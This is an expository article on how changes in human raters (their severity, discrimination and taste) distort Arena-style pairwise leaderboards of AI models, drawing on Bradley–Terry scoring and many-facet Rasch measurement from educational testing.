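# How Changes in Human Raters Distort Preference-Based Comparisons of AI Models

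## How crowd votes become a ranking of AI models

In a preference-based comparison of AI models, people read two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. This method suits tasks with no answer key, such as advice, explanation, creative writing and long conversations. The usual alternative, a fixed test with known answers, is cheap and repeatable. But Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) objected in *Chatbot Arena* that such tests leave out open-ended use, that their questions leak into training data over time, and that many complex tasks have no single right answer that anyone can establish. Their solution was Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can ask two unnamed chatbots a question and vote for the better reply. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

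Such a site relies on a crowd of raters, people who judge the quality of answers (on a voting site, also called voters). The crowd changes as newcomers arrive and regulars leave. Raters also get used to better answers, bring different questions, and come to like long or heavily formatted replies more or less than before. Any lasting change of this kind in how raters judge, whatever its cause, is called drift. Drift can make a model's score rise or fall even when the model hasn't changed. Examination boards have the same problem with human markers and have developed ways to detect and correct it, but unlike Arena's voters, their markers are identifiable and follow a marking scheme.

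Much depends on Arena's scores. Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and every major AI laboratory uses its leaderboard, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In mid-2026 Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that it had more than 10 million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. The company sells evaluations to the laboratories whose models it ranks, and these sales had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena now also publishes rankings that draw on the behaviour of AI agents at work, but its text leaderboard is still based on votes. On 22 November 2026 that leaderboard listed 427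 models, ranked from 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

### One vote, step by step

A visitor types a prompt, and two models answer side by side under neutral labels. The site does not suggest prompts, because Chiang and colleagues wanted a variety of real questions. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models until a difference shows, and then presses one of four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, "tie", or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the visitor votes.

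Chiang and colleagues had voters compare answers instead of scoring them out of ten because it is hard to hold a large and changing public to one grading rubric. Two people who disagree about what deserves a seven may still agree on which of two answers is better. The fourth button is an exception because voters who use it must judge whether either answer was good enough.

Since a redesign in May 2025, voters can continue a conversation after voting by asking a follow-up question, which goes to two newly drawn models. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that both new models receive the winning answer as part of the conversation so far. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each model instead receives the answer from its own side of the screen. About 70% of votes in that dataset were the first in their conversation, so in roughly three votes out of ten, the models were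 continuing a conversation that other models had partly written. The longest conversation had 118 votes.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the official ranking counts only votes cast before the voter sees the models' names, and it excludes votes from a separate mode in which visitors pick the two models themselves. Ordinary one-to-one chats did not contribute to the ranking until 2026. In March of that year, Arena began turning 10% of these chats into blind battles between two random models, and it has counted the resulting votes since 12 May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). These votes include no ties, and their prompts are longer, harder and involve more coding than those in other battles. The votes also showed a bias towards the answer on the left and another towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat, so Arena added terms to its statistical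 model to account for both biases.

### Who votes, and what Arena records about them

Anyone can vote as often as they like. In January 2024 the site had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 each, so the typical voter at that time was more like a casual visitor than a trained rater.

Outsiders can learn little about these voters. LMArena released 140,000 conversations from mid-2025, and the main fields it listed were the text of the conversation, the outcome, the position of the vote within its session, counts of length and formatting, and labels for the kind of question. None of these describes the voter. Votes in one continuous conversation share a session number, and LMArena assumes they come from one person, but no listed field links a person's session in May to their session in July. If verdicts change between those months, the data do not show whether different people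 were voting (composition change) or the same people were judging differently (within-rater change).

Arena itself has more information about its voters. Chiang and colleagues described a test that used internet addresses to find suspicious voters. They computed how unusual each new vote was compared with all earlier votes on the same pair of models, then combined the results for all votes from the same address. Since September 2025, Arena has removed the votes of users whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous, so it must have some way to group votes by user. It also thins out the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes, and drops conversations in which someone tries to make a model reveal its name, which removes at most another 4%. All these filters are meant to catch careless or manipulated votes, so they don't exclude an honest voter whose standards have changed.

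### How the site picks pairs

Chiang and colleagues more often drew the pairs of models for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty in the results, usually models of similar strength. By April 2025, the site was showing the best and newest models more often because visitors came for them, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025). A year later, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) said that models were typically equally likely to be drawn, but that their chances could be adjusted, for example to favour new or leading models. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps equal chances as the default and allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

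Companies can also enter unreleased models under codenames. Every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and in at least 20% of battles both are public. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically gets more, before Arena lists it.

Uneven sampling would distort the scores if uncorrected, so Arena gives less weight to votes on pairs that come up often. Arena states that this reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities it uses. This is true of differences in how often pairs appear, but it assumes that a given pair would get the same verdicts no matter when the site showed it.

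### From votes to rating points

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns the votes into scores. It gives each competitor one number, its strength, and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two strengths. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

When the two strengths are equal, the probability that A wins is one half. The natural logarithm of the odds that A wins is a − b, so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at two to one, and B beats C at two to one, the model predicts that A beats C at four to one. The leaderboard depends on such chains because 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs, and voters may never have directly compared a chatbot from 2023 with one from late 2026.

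A computer searches for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards then publish the strengths in rating points, the units of the Elo scale from chess. Arena multiplies by 400 and adds 1,000, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". (The factor of 400 belongs to logarithms in base ten. For natural logarithms, as in the formula above, it is 400 divided by ln 10, or about 174.) With A and B now standing for the two ratings, the formula becomes

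P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

For a 100-point lead, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is 0.562, and 1 divided by 1.562 is 0.64, so the stronger model should win about 64% of the time, ignoring ties. The expected win rates for other gaps are as follows.

| Lead in rating points | Odds for the stronger model | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |
| 34 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
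| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The top two rows come from the leaderboard of 22 November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of the second model and 34 ahead of the fifteenth. The models ranked fifth to tenth were within 6 points of one another. An influence that shifts a model's score by ten points is therefore enough to reorder several of the best-known models at the top.

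When LMSYS, the academic group behind Arena, launched the site with the post *Chatbot Arena* (2023), it used the same base-ten formula but with Elo's updating rule, which takes games in order and shifts both ratings a little after each one. The group switched to Bradley–Terry that December. LMSYS's second *Chatbot Arena* post (2023) pointed out that standard Elo systems assume a player's performance changes over time, as a chess player's does. A fixed version of a model does not change, so it makes sense to fit all its votes at once and ignore their order. But this also treats votes from 2024 and 2026 as if the same public had cast them.

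### The level of the scale is a convention

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 50 points to every model leaves each predicted win rate unchanged. The votes therefore cannot determine whether the leader has 1,527 points or 1,577, and someone has to set the overall level. Chiang and colleagues set the first model's strength to zero in their equations. For its charts of scores over time, LMArena fixed an older open model, mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1, at 1,114 points and measured all other models relative to it. A model used this way is an anchor, meaning an item, rater or model that analysts assume stays constant so that they can put scores from different dates on one scale.

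LMArena says this anchoring makes scores comparable across periods, but that holds only if voters' opinion of Mixtral, relative to the other models, stays the same. If voters tired of its plain style and it slipped by 30 points against every other model, its score would stay fixed at 1,114 and all the other scores would rise by 30 points. A reader could mistake this for general progress, because a chart with one anchor would look the same in either case.

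Arena's margins of error show how much a score might have differed with another batch of votes from the same crowd. Arena uses them to give each model a "rank spread", the best and worst place it could plausibly hold. The margins don't account for changes in the crowd, and collecting more votes narrows them without removing the effect of those changes. With millions of votes, a small change in the crowd can easily shift a score by more than its margin of error.

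### Confounds

A confound is something other than the model that affects its score and is correlated with when people judged it or who judged it. Both conditions must hold. A habit of preferring the answer on the left affects individual votes, but if the site assigns sides at random, the habit helps each model about as often as it hurts. A rise in weekend traffic is correlated with dates, but it doesn't affect scores unless weekend voters prefer different models. If a company quietly changes a model but keeps its name, the resulting change in score is legitimate because the model itself is different.

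A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose model X beats model Y 64% of the time among hobbyists and 50% of the time among programmers. If each group casts half the votes, X wins 57% of them and leads by 49 rating points. If programmers cast three quarters of the votes, X wins 53.5% and leads by 24. X's lead shrinks by 25 points, most of the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026, even though neither the models nor any voter's preferences have changed.

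Models join and leave Arena at different times, so they face different crowds, and the link between crowd and date is hard to avoid. Since September 2025, Arena has allowed for a version of this problem by marking a score as "preliminary" when the votes date from before the model's public release. It explains that scores may shift as prompts and votes change after the launch.

Four changes among voters could act as confounds. First, different people may vote, as in the case of the programmers. Second, the prompt mix (the shares of different kinds of question) may shift from creative writing towards coding, which would favour models that code well. Third, voters' taste in style may change, for instance towards shorter answers or away from bullet points, and Arena's statistical adjustment for style deals with only part of this. Fourth, voters may become stricter. Educational testers call a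 rater's general tendency to give low marks "severity", and they use the many-facet Rasch model to estimate it separately from the quality of the work.

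## How educational testing separates a rater's severity from the quality of the work

In October 2001, 307 candidates took the writing section of TestDaF, an exam in German as a foreign language. Eighteen specialists in teaching German marked the essays after extensive training, and two of them read each essay independently. Thomas Eckes of the TestDaF Institute analysed their marks in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) and found that some candidates' results depended on which raters they were assigned.

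Each rater gave three marks from 2 to 5, for overall impression, treatment of the task and language. A candidate's level was the rounded average of six marks, three from each of two raters. Candidate 111 had the two harshest of the eighteen raters and averaged 4.33, which meant level 4. Eckes estimated that raters of average severity would have given 4.84, and so level 5, the highest. Candidate 059 had two lenient raters and averaged 4.50, just enough for level 5. Eckes estimated that raters of average severity would have given 4.12, and so level 4.

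Examination boards traditionally guard against this by training raters, having two people mark each piece of work and checking how often they agree. But agreement can be misleading. Raters 13 and 16, the two who marked Candidate 111, gave the same level to 12 of the 20 essays they shared, one of the highest rates of agreement in the examination. They agreed because both were harsh. Rater 13 and the lenient Rater 03 agreed on only 5 of 21 essays. Yet Rater 03 never gave a lower level than Rater 13, and they ranked the essays in a broadly similar order. Most of their disagreement was a consistent difference in severity, which a statistician can estimate and remove.

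### Severity, central tendency and halo

Raters can differ greatly in severity, the general tendency to give low marks. On a scale with only four steps, Rater 16's marks averaged 1.23 points lower than those of the lenient Rater 07, after adjustment for differences in the essays they read.

A rater shows central tendency by avoiding the ends of the scale. On a seven-point scale, such a rater might give an excellent answer a 5 and a terrible one a 3. The rater's average score can look normal, but the scores for good and bad work are too close together.

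A halo effect occurs when one impression affects marks that ought to be separate. A rater who admires an essay's vocabulary may also mark it high for completeness, even though it leaves out half the task. Several marks from this rater then carry little more information than one.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which Michael Linacre set out in 1989, estimates the raters' severity and the quality of the work at the same time. It extends a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, in which a person's chance of answering a test question correctly depends only on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Linacre allowed for further "facets", meaning any feature of the situation that affects marks systematically, such as the rater. A common form of the model is

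log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − task difficulty − rater severity − category threshold

Here P_k is the probability that the rater gives mark k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next mark down. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of the higher mark against the lower one, measured in logits. An increase of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and corresponds to about 174 rating points on Arena's scale.

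Quality is what the examiners want to measure. Task difficulty accounts for high marks being harder to earn on some tasks or marking criteria. In the TestDaF data, for example, raters gave lower marks for language than for overall impression. Rater severity lowers the odds of a higher mark by the same factor for every piece of work. The category threshold is the extra difficulty of moving from one particular mark to the next, so the steps of the scale can differ in width.

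Suppose raters can only accept or reject an answer, and the threshold between these verdicts is zero. An answer has a quality of 1 logit, and the task has a difficulty of 0. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of acceptance are 1 − 0 − (−0.5) = 1.5, so the probability of acceptance is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or 82%. For a rater with a severity of +0.5, the log-odds are 0.5 and the probability is 62%. The table also includes a weaker answer with a quality of 0.

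| Quality of the answer | Accepted by the lenient rater (−0.5) | Accepted by the severe rater (+0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 logit | 82% | 62% |
| 0 logits | 62% | 38% |

When a scale has more than two marks, the same calculation applies to each step. Eckes estimated the three TestDaF thresholds at −3.60, −0.10 and 3.70 logits. Candidate 213, whose estimated proficiency was 1.29, was marked by the severe Rater 13 (2.09) and the lenient Rater 03 (−2.01). Based on these estimates, on a criterion of average difficulty, Rater 13 had a 64% chance of giving a 3, while Rater 03 had a 59% chance of giving a 4 and a 39% chance of giving a 5. Rater 13 actually gave 3, 3 and 3, and Rater 03 gave 5, 5 and 4.

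To correct a candidate's score, the analyst replaces the actual raters' severities with the average severity and calculates the mark the model predicts. Eckes calls this predicted mark the fair average. For Candidate 213 it was 3.88, almost the same as the raw average of 3.83, because the effects of the harsh rater and the lenient one had cancelled out.

The eighteen raters' severities spanned 4.64 logits, about a third of the range among the candidates. For the same essay, the most lenient rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring marks were about a hundred times those of the most severe. Using fair averages instead of raw ones would have moved 53 candidates, or 17%, by one level, 41 down and 12 up. Eckes cites research showing that training makes raters more consistent but rarely makes them similarly severe. The model therefore allows for differences in severity, provided that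 each rater applies the same standard throughout.

### Why raters must share work

A single verdict cannot show whether the rater was harsh or the work was poor. In the table above, the severe rater has the same 62% chance of accepting the better answer as the lenient rater has of accepting the weaker one.

Having both raters judge the same answers makes it possible to separate their severity from the quality of the work. The two raters' log-odds are 1.5 and 0.5 for the better answer, and 0.5 and −0.5 for the weaker one. The gap between the raters is one logit for both answers, so it must come from the raters. An analyst can estimate this gap from the shared answers and use it to adjust ratings of answers that only one of the two has judged. This works only if severity is additive, meaning that the gap is the same for all work. If a rater is strict about long answers and relaxed about short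 ones, no single adjustment is right for both.

Two raters can be compared without marking any of the same work, as long as a chain of shared work connects them. Most of the TestDaF raters had essays in common with only one or two colleagues, which left three unconnected groups of seven, eight and two raters. With only these data, it would have been impossible to tell whether low marks in one group came from severe raters or weak candidates. The organisers solved this by having an eighteenth rater mark two of the essays marked by each of the other seventeen, so a few dozen extra readings were enough to put all the raters on the same scale.

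Links between raters matter because raters usually see different work. If every rater marks everything, differences in severity don't distort the ranking. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative teamwork with generative AI, four raters scored all 148 submissions, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Correcting for severity left the teams' average scores unchanged because the same four people had scored every team. The raters still ranked the submissions differently, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.55, and a correction for severity cannot remove that disagreement. Few examinations can have every rater read everything, so most rely on partial overlap.

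As with Arena's votes, even a well-connected set of marks does not determine the overall level of the scale. Analysts usually set the average severity to zero, so a fair average is the mark that an average member of this panel would give. If the whole panel was too harsh, analysts cannot tell from the marks alone, and Eckes suggests using benchmark ratings in that case. The basic model also gives each rater one severity for the whole examination, although a rater's standards may change during it.

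### Infit and outfit

Once estimated, the model gives an expected mark for every rating. The difference between the actual and the expected mark is the residual. Some variation is normal, so the analyst divides each residual by the standard deviation that the model predicts for that rating, then squares the result. The average of these squares over all of a rater's marks is the rater's outfit, which is about 1 if the marks vary as much as the model predicts.

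Infit uses the same residuals but gives more weight to ratings whose outcome was uncertain. It is the sum of the squared raw residuals divided by the sum of their expected variances, which makes it less sensitive to a single very unexpected rating. Suppose the lenient rater from the example gives 99 verdicts on answers of quality 1, whose variation matches the model's predictions, and then rejects an answer of quality 4 that had a 99% chance of acceptance. That rejection raises outfit from 1 to about 1.9, but infit only to about 1.07. High outfit with normal infit therefore points to an occasional slip, while high infit points to a rater who is erratic on ordinary work.

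Linacre treats infit values between 0.5 and 1.5 as useful for measurement. Others prefer about 0.7 to 1.3, especially when much depends on the result. In the TestDaF data, infit ranged from 0.75 to 1.39. Rater 16, the harshest, had an infit of 0.93. This rater was severe but consistent, so the model can correct for the severity.

Values well below 1 can also be a warning, because they mean that a rater's marks vary less than they should. This can be a sign of central tendency or of a halo effect. Eckes offers another explanation, that two insecure raters who know their marks will be compared may consult each other, or one may imitate the other.

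### Treating misfit as information, or adding parameters

Statisticians disagree about what to do when ratings don't fit a model. Rasch practitioners keep the model and question the data. They treat a poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or the concept that the test is supposed to measure (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026, *Rating the Raters*). They might then retrain a rater, rewrite a question or merge two marks that raters cannot tell apart.

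When one rater judges two answers to the same task, subtracting one log-odds of acceptance from the other removes the rater's severity and leaves only the difference in quality. Every rater therefore gives the same comparison, apart from chance. But raters may also differ in discrimination, meaning how reliably their verdicts follow real differences in quality, which can be modeled by multiplying each rater's log-odds by a number specific to that rater. Suppose two raters have severity 0 and discriminations of 1 and 2. The first accepts an answer of quality 1 with a probability of 73%, and the second with 88%. For an answer of quality −1, the figures are 27% and 12%. The second rater is more generous to good work and harsher on bad work, so which rater is stricter depends on the quality of the answer.

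The Measuring Hate Speech corpus applies the Rasch approach to ratings from a large crowd. In it, 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Seventy of the comments received more than 200 ratings each and served as the foundation of the scale. The genocide question originally offered five answers, but the thresholds between them did not work properly for human raters, so the corpus's creators merged the five answers into two and did not change the model. Sachdeva and Boudol later used the human scale to evaluate AI systems that rate comments.

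Other specialists in item response theory, the wider family of models to which Rasch's belongs, prefer models that fit how raters actually behave. Uto and Ueno (2020), in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, gave each rater a severity, a discrimination (which they call consistency) and a personal set of thresholds. They then simulated 30 candidates, 5 tasks and 10 raters, and replaced half of the marks from six of the raters with random ones. A many-facet model with personal thresholds but equal discrimination estimated the candidates' abilities with an average error of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for their fuller model. Both models still ranked the candidates well, since the correlation between estimated and true abilities was 0.96 for the simpler model and 0.98 for the fuller one.

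Every added parameter also leaves fewer ratings to estimate each one. Uto and Ueno point out that accuracy improves only if the better fit outweighs this loss. Work on richer models continues, and *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticizes existing versions of the many-facet Rasch model for assuming that a rater is equally severe with everyone and that the order of marking has no effect.

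The more practical approach depends on whether the raters are still available. An examination board can call back an erratic rater and have someone else re-mark the essays. Researchers who download an old set of ratings can't, so an extra parameter may be their only way to use an erratic rater's marks without trusting them too much.

### Applying the model to ratings of AI output

Some researchers now use the model to examine or combine human ratings of AI output. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) asked veterinary students and practitioners how much harm could follow if a claim in an AI answer were wrong and a vet acted on it. Three people rated each of 4,068 claims from 1 to 5. Their agreement was modest, at 0.467 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers used the model to estimate how sensitive each rater was to potential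 harm, and to combine the ratings.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) applied this method to ratings that three experts and five crowd workers gave to 1,600 machine-written news summaries. After allowing for severity, they found that raters strayed further from their expected marks when judging coherence than when judging relevance. Differences in severity therefore explain the relevance marks better than the coherence marks.

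In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) set out to show how a correction changes a ranking of AI models, which neither of the projects above set out to do. They reanalysed 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had published from its early research on training models with human feedback. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 17 versions of AI models and two baselines, one written by people and the other made up of the article's first three sentences.

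Three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale far more than the others. In the raw averages, a model called T5 ranked first among the AI systems, followed by a model trained on ordinary news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback moved ahead of all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the larger model's rise to its raters, who had scored severely and avoided the extremes.

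The change of order is hard to interpret. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a statistical model with no rater terms, and the larger human-feedback model still rose from third place to second. Part of its rise therefore came from converting marks to logits, not from correcting for raters. They also report that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. To the extent that this is true, the same raters scored all the AI models, and severity should largely have cancelled out, as it did for the 148 team submissions. A large change of order would then need another cause, such as central tendency.

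The way Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model may be another cause. They analyzed each of the 19 sources of summaries separately, because a joint analysis with the source as a facet had no unique solution. Each analysis set its own zero, so comparing results across sources assumes that the zeros coincide, which cannot be checked from the ratings. The same rater's estimated severity also varied between sources. That could be noise, since some estimates rested on few ratings, or it could mean that raters really were harsher on some models than on others, in which case severity was not additive. Many summaries had only one rater, and the data contain no independent measure of quality to show whether the new order is closer to the truth. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept.

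Safety ratings raise a different problem, because raters may disagree for good reasons. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected judgements of conversations in which people had tried to draw harmful replies from a chatbot. They recruited raters of different genders and ethnic backgrounds to record how views of safety differ. Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, randomly sampled 5 raters and 100 conversations from this dataset. Each rater had answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy breaches, and each conversation also had an overall rating.

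The five raters' severities ran from −0.83 to 1.66, a range of 2.49 logits. On the same conversation and question, the least severe rater had about twelve times the most severe rater's odds of choosing the more harmful of two neighbouring answers. Severe raters give lower scores, and a low score in this analysis means less harm, so the most "severe" rater hardly ever reported any harm and was the most lenient towards the chatbot. Pairs of raters gave the same answer between 28% and 63% of the time, depending on the pair. Yet infit was between 0.89 and 1.16 for all five, so each rater applied their own standard consistently.

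In other checks, Niu and colleagues found that the questions did not measure a single kind of harm. Raters agreed moderately well about political affiliation but hardly at all about breaches of policy. Using a single harm score for each conversation and a single severity for each rater hides these differences. Aroyo and colleagues had also computed the overall rating from the other answers, marking a conversation unsafe if any answer was "yes". Niu and colleagues analysed this rating as a sixth question, although the model assumes that each answer adds information of its own.

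They reported no corrected scores for the conversations. A correction would not have changed the order, because all five raters judged all 100 conversations, and when the data are complete, the Rasch model ranks conversations exactly as their raw totals do. Severity would matter if different raters had judged different conversations, as happens in most large rating projects. But Niu and colleagues doubt that the differences in this dataset are errors. A rater who sees harm where others don't may be noticing something they miss, and adjusting everyone to the average rater would erase the variety of views that Aroyo and colleagues set out to record.

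## Which differences between raters can change a ranking made from pairwise votes

British examination boards used to compare their standards by asking examiners whether single scripts from another board were above, at or below the standard of the examiners' own board. The results depended partly on how demanding each examiner was. In the 1990s the boards began showing examiners two scripts and asking which was better. The main advantage of this method, according to *Paired Comparison Methods* (Bramley, 2007), is that the examiners' internal standards cancel out. Arena's voters also choose between two answers, so differences in their severity cancel out too, but some other differences between raters do not.

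### Why severity cancels

Suppose a rater reads answers A and B. The rater's impression of each depends on its quality, the rater's severity and some random error:

impression of A = quality of A − severity + error in judging A

impression of B = quality of B − severity + error in judging B

The rater votes for the answer that made the better impression, so only the difference between the two lines matters. Severity appears in both and drops out:

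difference = quality of A − quality of B + difference between the errors

If the difference between the errors in judging A and B follows a standard logistic distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance that A wins. If A is one logit better than B, a lenient rater and a severe one each prefer A 73% of the time, although the lenient rater would accept far more answers when judging them one at a time.

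Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, proved that comparing items in pairs removes the effect of rater severity before any analysis begins, however severity is distributed among the raters. The proof formalised a remark by Louis Thurstone, the psychologist who founded the theory of paired comparisons, that a reader in a generous mood will think better of both handwriting samples in a pair. A crowd could therefore become harsher every year without changing model A's expected share of decisive votes against model B. Severity also cannot be estimated from those votes, so correcting for severity alone cannot change the ranking.

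This limits how much can be borrowed directly from educational testing. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the judge of an AI model as a rater with a severity, and counts it as a measurement failure if a model drops in the ranking because a strict judge replaced a lenient one. But the formula it proposes for comparisons has no term for severity, though it has terms for the two models' abilities, the position of the answers and a judge's affinity for particular models.

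Andrich also cited a study in which Wainer, Fairbank and Hough asked people in four communities about 51 events that force changes in a person's life, then had two groups of students compare five of these events in pairs. The two methods gave equivalent values once the researchers adjusted the zero point and unit of the scale. The test was likely to show agreement, because the researchers had kept only events that all four communities ordered the same way.

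A rater's severity cancels out of a comparison only if it lowers both answers' scores by the same amount, which is not always true. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined AI systems that marked essays from ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving examination, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The systems' average marks ranged from 30 points above the human marks to 189 points below them, and the difference varied with the quality of the essay. Severity does not cancel if a rater is harsher on good work than on bad, which narrows the gap between two answers and amounts to lower discrimination. Nor does it cancel if a rater is harsher on long answers, which is a difference in taste.

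### Discrimination changes the size of the gaps

Voters' discrimination multiplies the difference in strength between two models. A 100-point lead normally gives the stronger model 64% of the votes. If discrimination halves, because voters read less carefully or the models' answers are harder to tell apart, the same lead has the effect of a 50-point lead, and the stronger model wins only 57% of the votes.

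*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that when discrimination halves equally for every comparison, every gap between scores halves and the order stays the same. The smaller gaps might still lead a reader to conclude that progress had slowed. With Mixtral fixed at 1,114 points, a model 200 points above it would fall from 1,314 to 1,214, and one 200 points below it would rise from 914 to 1,014. Halving discrimination also means collecting about four times as many votes to tell which of two close models is better, because in Xing's analysis the number needed grows with the inverse square of discrimination.

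The problem is worse if discrimination differs from pair to pair. Xing gives an example with three models, restated here in rating points. A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. Voters easily see that B is better than C, but A's advantages are hard to notice.

| Pair | Better model's share of votes | Lead implied by these votes alone |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 53% | 20 points |
| A against C | 53% | 20 points |
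| B against C | 64% | 100 points |

Every majority favours the better model. But no single set of scores reproduces all three leads, since a 20-point lead for A over B and a 100-point lead for B over C would put A 120 points ahead of C. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit gives about 66 points to B, 53 to A and 0 to C. B ranks above A, even though A beats it head to head, because B wins so easily against C. Arena's reweighting cannot prevent this, because it corrects for uneven numbers of votes and these are already equal.

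A near-even result could mean that two answers are equally good or that voters missed a large difference. More votes of the same kind make the percentage more precise but do not show which explanation is correct.

### Estimating an ability for each voter

Ordinary Elo and Bradley–Terry scoring apply one discrimination to everybody. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, replaced it with an ability θ for each voter k:

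P(A beats B according to voter k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ_k (a − b)))

A computer estimates the models' strengths and the voters' abilities together. A voter with a high ability nearly always chooses the model with the higher estimated strength. A voter with an ability of zero chooses at random, and one with a negative ability tends to choose the model with the lower estimated strength.

Reversing the sign of every model's strength and every voter's ability leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a ranking and its reverse fit the votes equally well. Liu and colleagues chose between them by requiring the abilities to sum to one, on the assumption that most voters judge responsibly. When they dropped this rule and ran the calculation from five random starting points, two runs gave one ranking and three gave its reverse.

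Liu and colleagues tested the method on Arena votes from April to June 2023. The release held 33,000 conversations from 13,000 IP addresses, but estimating someone's ability takes many votes, so they kept only voters with at least 50. That left 42 voters, 20 models and 4,321 votes, or about 13% of the conversations. The average squared error in predicting votes fell from 0.1238 with ordinary Elo to 0.1208. The predictions also separated wins from losses better, scoring 0.758 instead of 0.749 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. These gains are close in size to the margins reported around the figures, which are 0.003 and 0.007.

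The ranking hardly changed. In the paper's main example, Vicuna-7B overtook Koala-13B, but it also did so when the method left out voter abilities. The change therefore came from fitting all the votes at once instead of one by one, which Arena started doing in December 2023.

The method did better against simulated bad voters. Liu and colleagues corrupted the votes of up to half the voters by changing results at random, reversing them, turning them all into ties or mixing these tactics. Turning votes into ties barely affected any method. Under the other tactics, am-ELO reduced the disagreement between the corrupted ranking and the original to 30% of what the ordinary methods produced. It also identified the corrupted voters with a score of about 90%, or up to 95% with a slightly stricter cut-off, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

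Honest voters with unusual preferences are a harder problem, and the simulations did not cover them. Someone who values brevity when most voters reward detail will often disagree with the overall ranking and receive a low ability score. Liu and colleagues propose warning or excluding voters whose score is negative or below a threshold, which could remove this person along with the saboteurs. They acknowledge that the score mainly captures how well a voter tells models apart and agrees with others. The score is also constant over time, so a voter who judged carefully in April and carelessly in June gets an intermediate score.

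Other methods distinguish careless raters from hostile ones. Crowd-BT, a 2013 model, estimates how often each worker's answers are flipped. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) argues that this approach suits random or malicious workers but not AI judges, which rarely sabotage a ranking but vary in how well they detect small differences. Its method gives each judge a discrimination parameter to represent this ability and provides confidence intervals for both the judges and the models.

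### Why discrimination leaves the Rasch family

Andrich showed that the Bradley–Terry formula is identical to the Rasch model's equation for comparing two items. This equivalence no longer holds when each voter is given a separate discrimination parameter. Wright (1988) explains why in *Rasch Model derived from Thurstone's Scaling Requirements*, starting from Thurstone's requirement that an instrument, such as a yardstick, measure the same way whatever object it is used on. Wright interpreted this to mean that a comparison between two test questions must give the same result whoever answers them.

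For Arena, the equivalent condition is that the difference between two models must not depend on the voter. Differences in voters' severity don't violate this condition, but differences in their discrimination do. If A leads B by 100 points, a voter with a discrimination of 1 prefers A 64% of the time, and a voter with a discrimination of 2 does so 76% of the time. Both voters favor A, but by different amounts, so the size of A's lead depends on who votes as well as on the models.

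In am-ELO, for example, voters' abilities must sum to one, so doubling the number of voters by adding others just like them halves each ability and doubles every gap between the AI models' scores. An analyst can rescale the scores afterwards, but must first decide which voters define the unit. Wright concluded that a statistical model with a discrimination parameter cannot produce a scale that is independent of the people used to build it. This dependence may be acceptable to someone who only wants the order of the AI models, but it matters more when a laboratory compares the size of its lead in two different years.

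### Taste can reorder models

Taste adds a term that differs between the two answers:

log-odds that A wins = (quality of A − quality of B) + (taste for A − taste for B)

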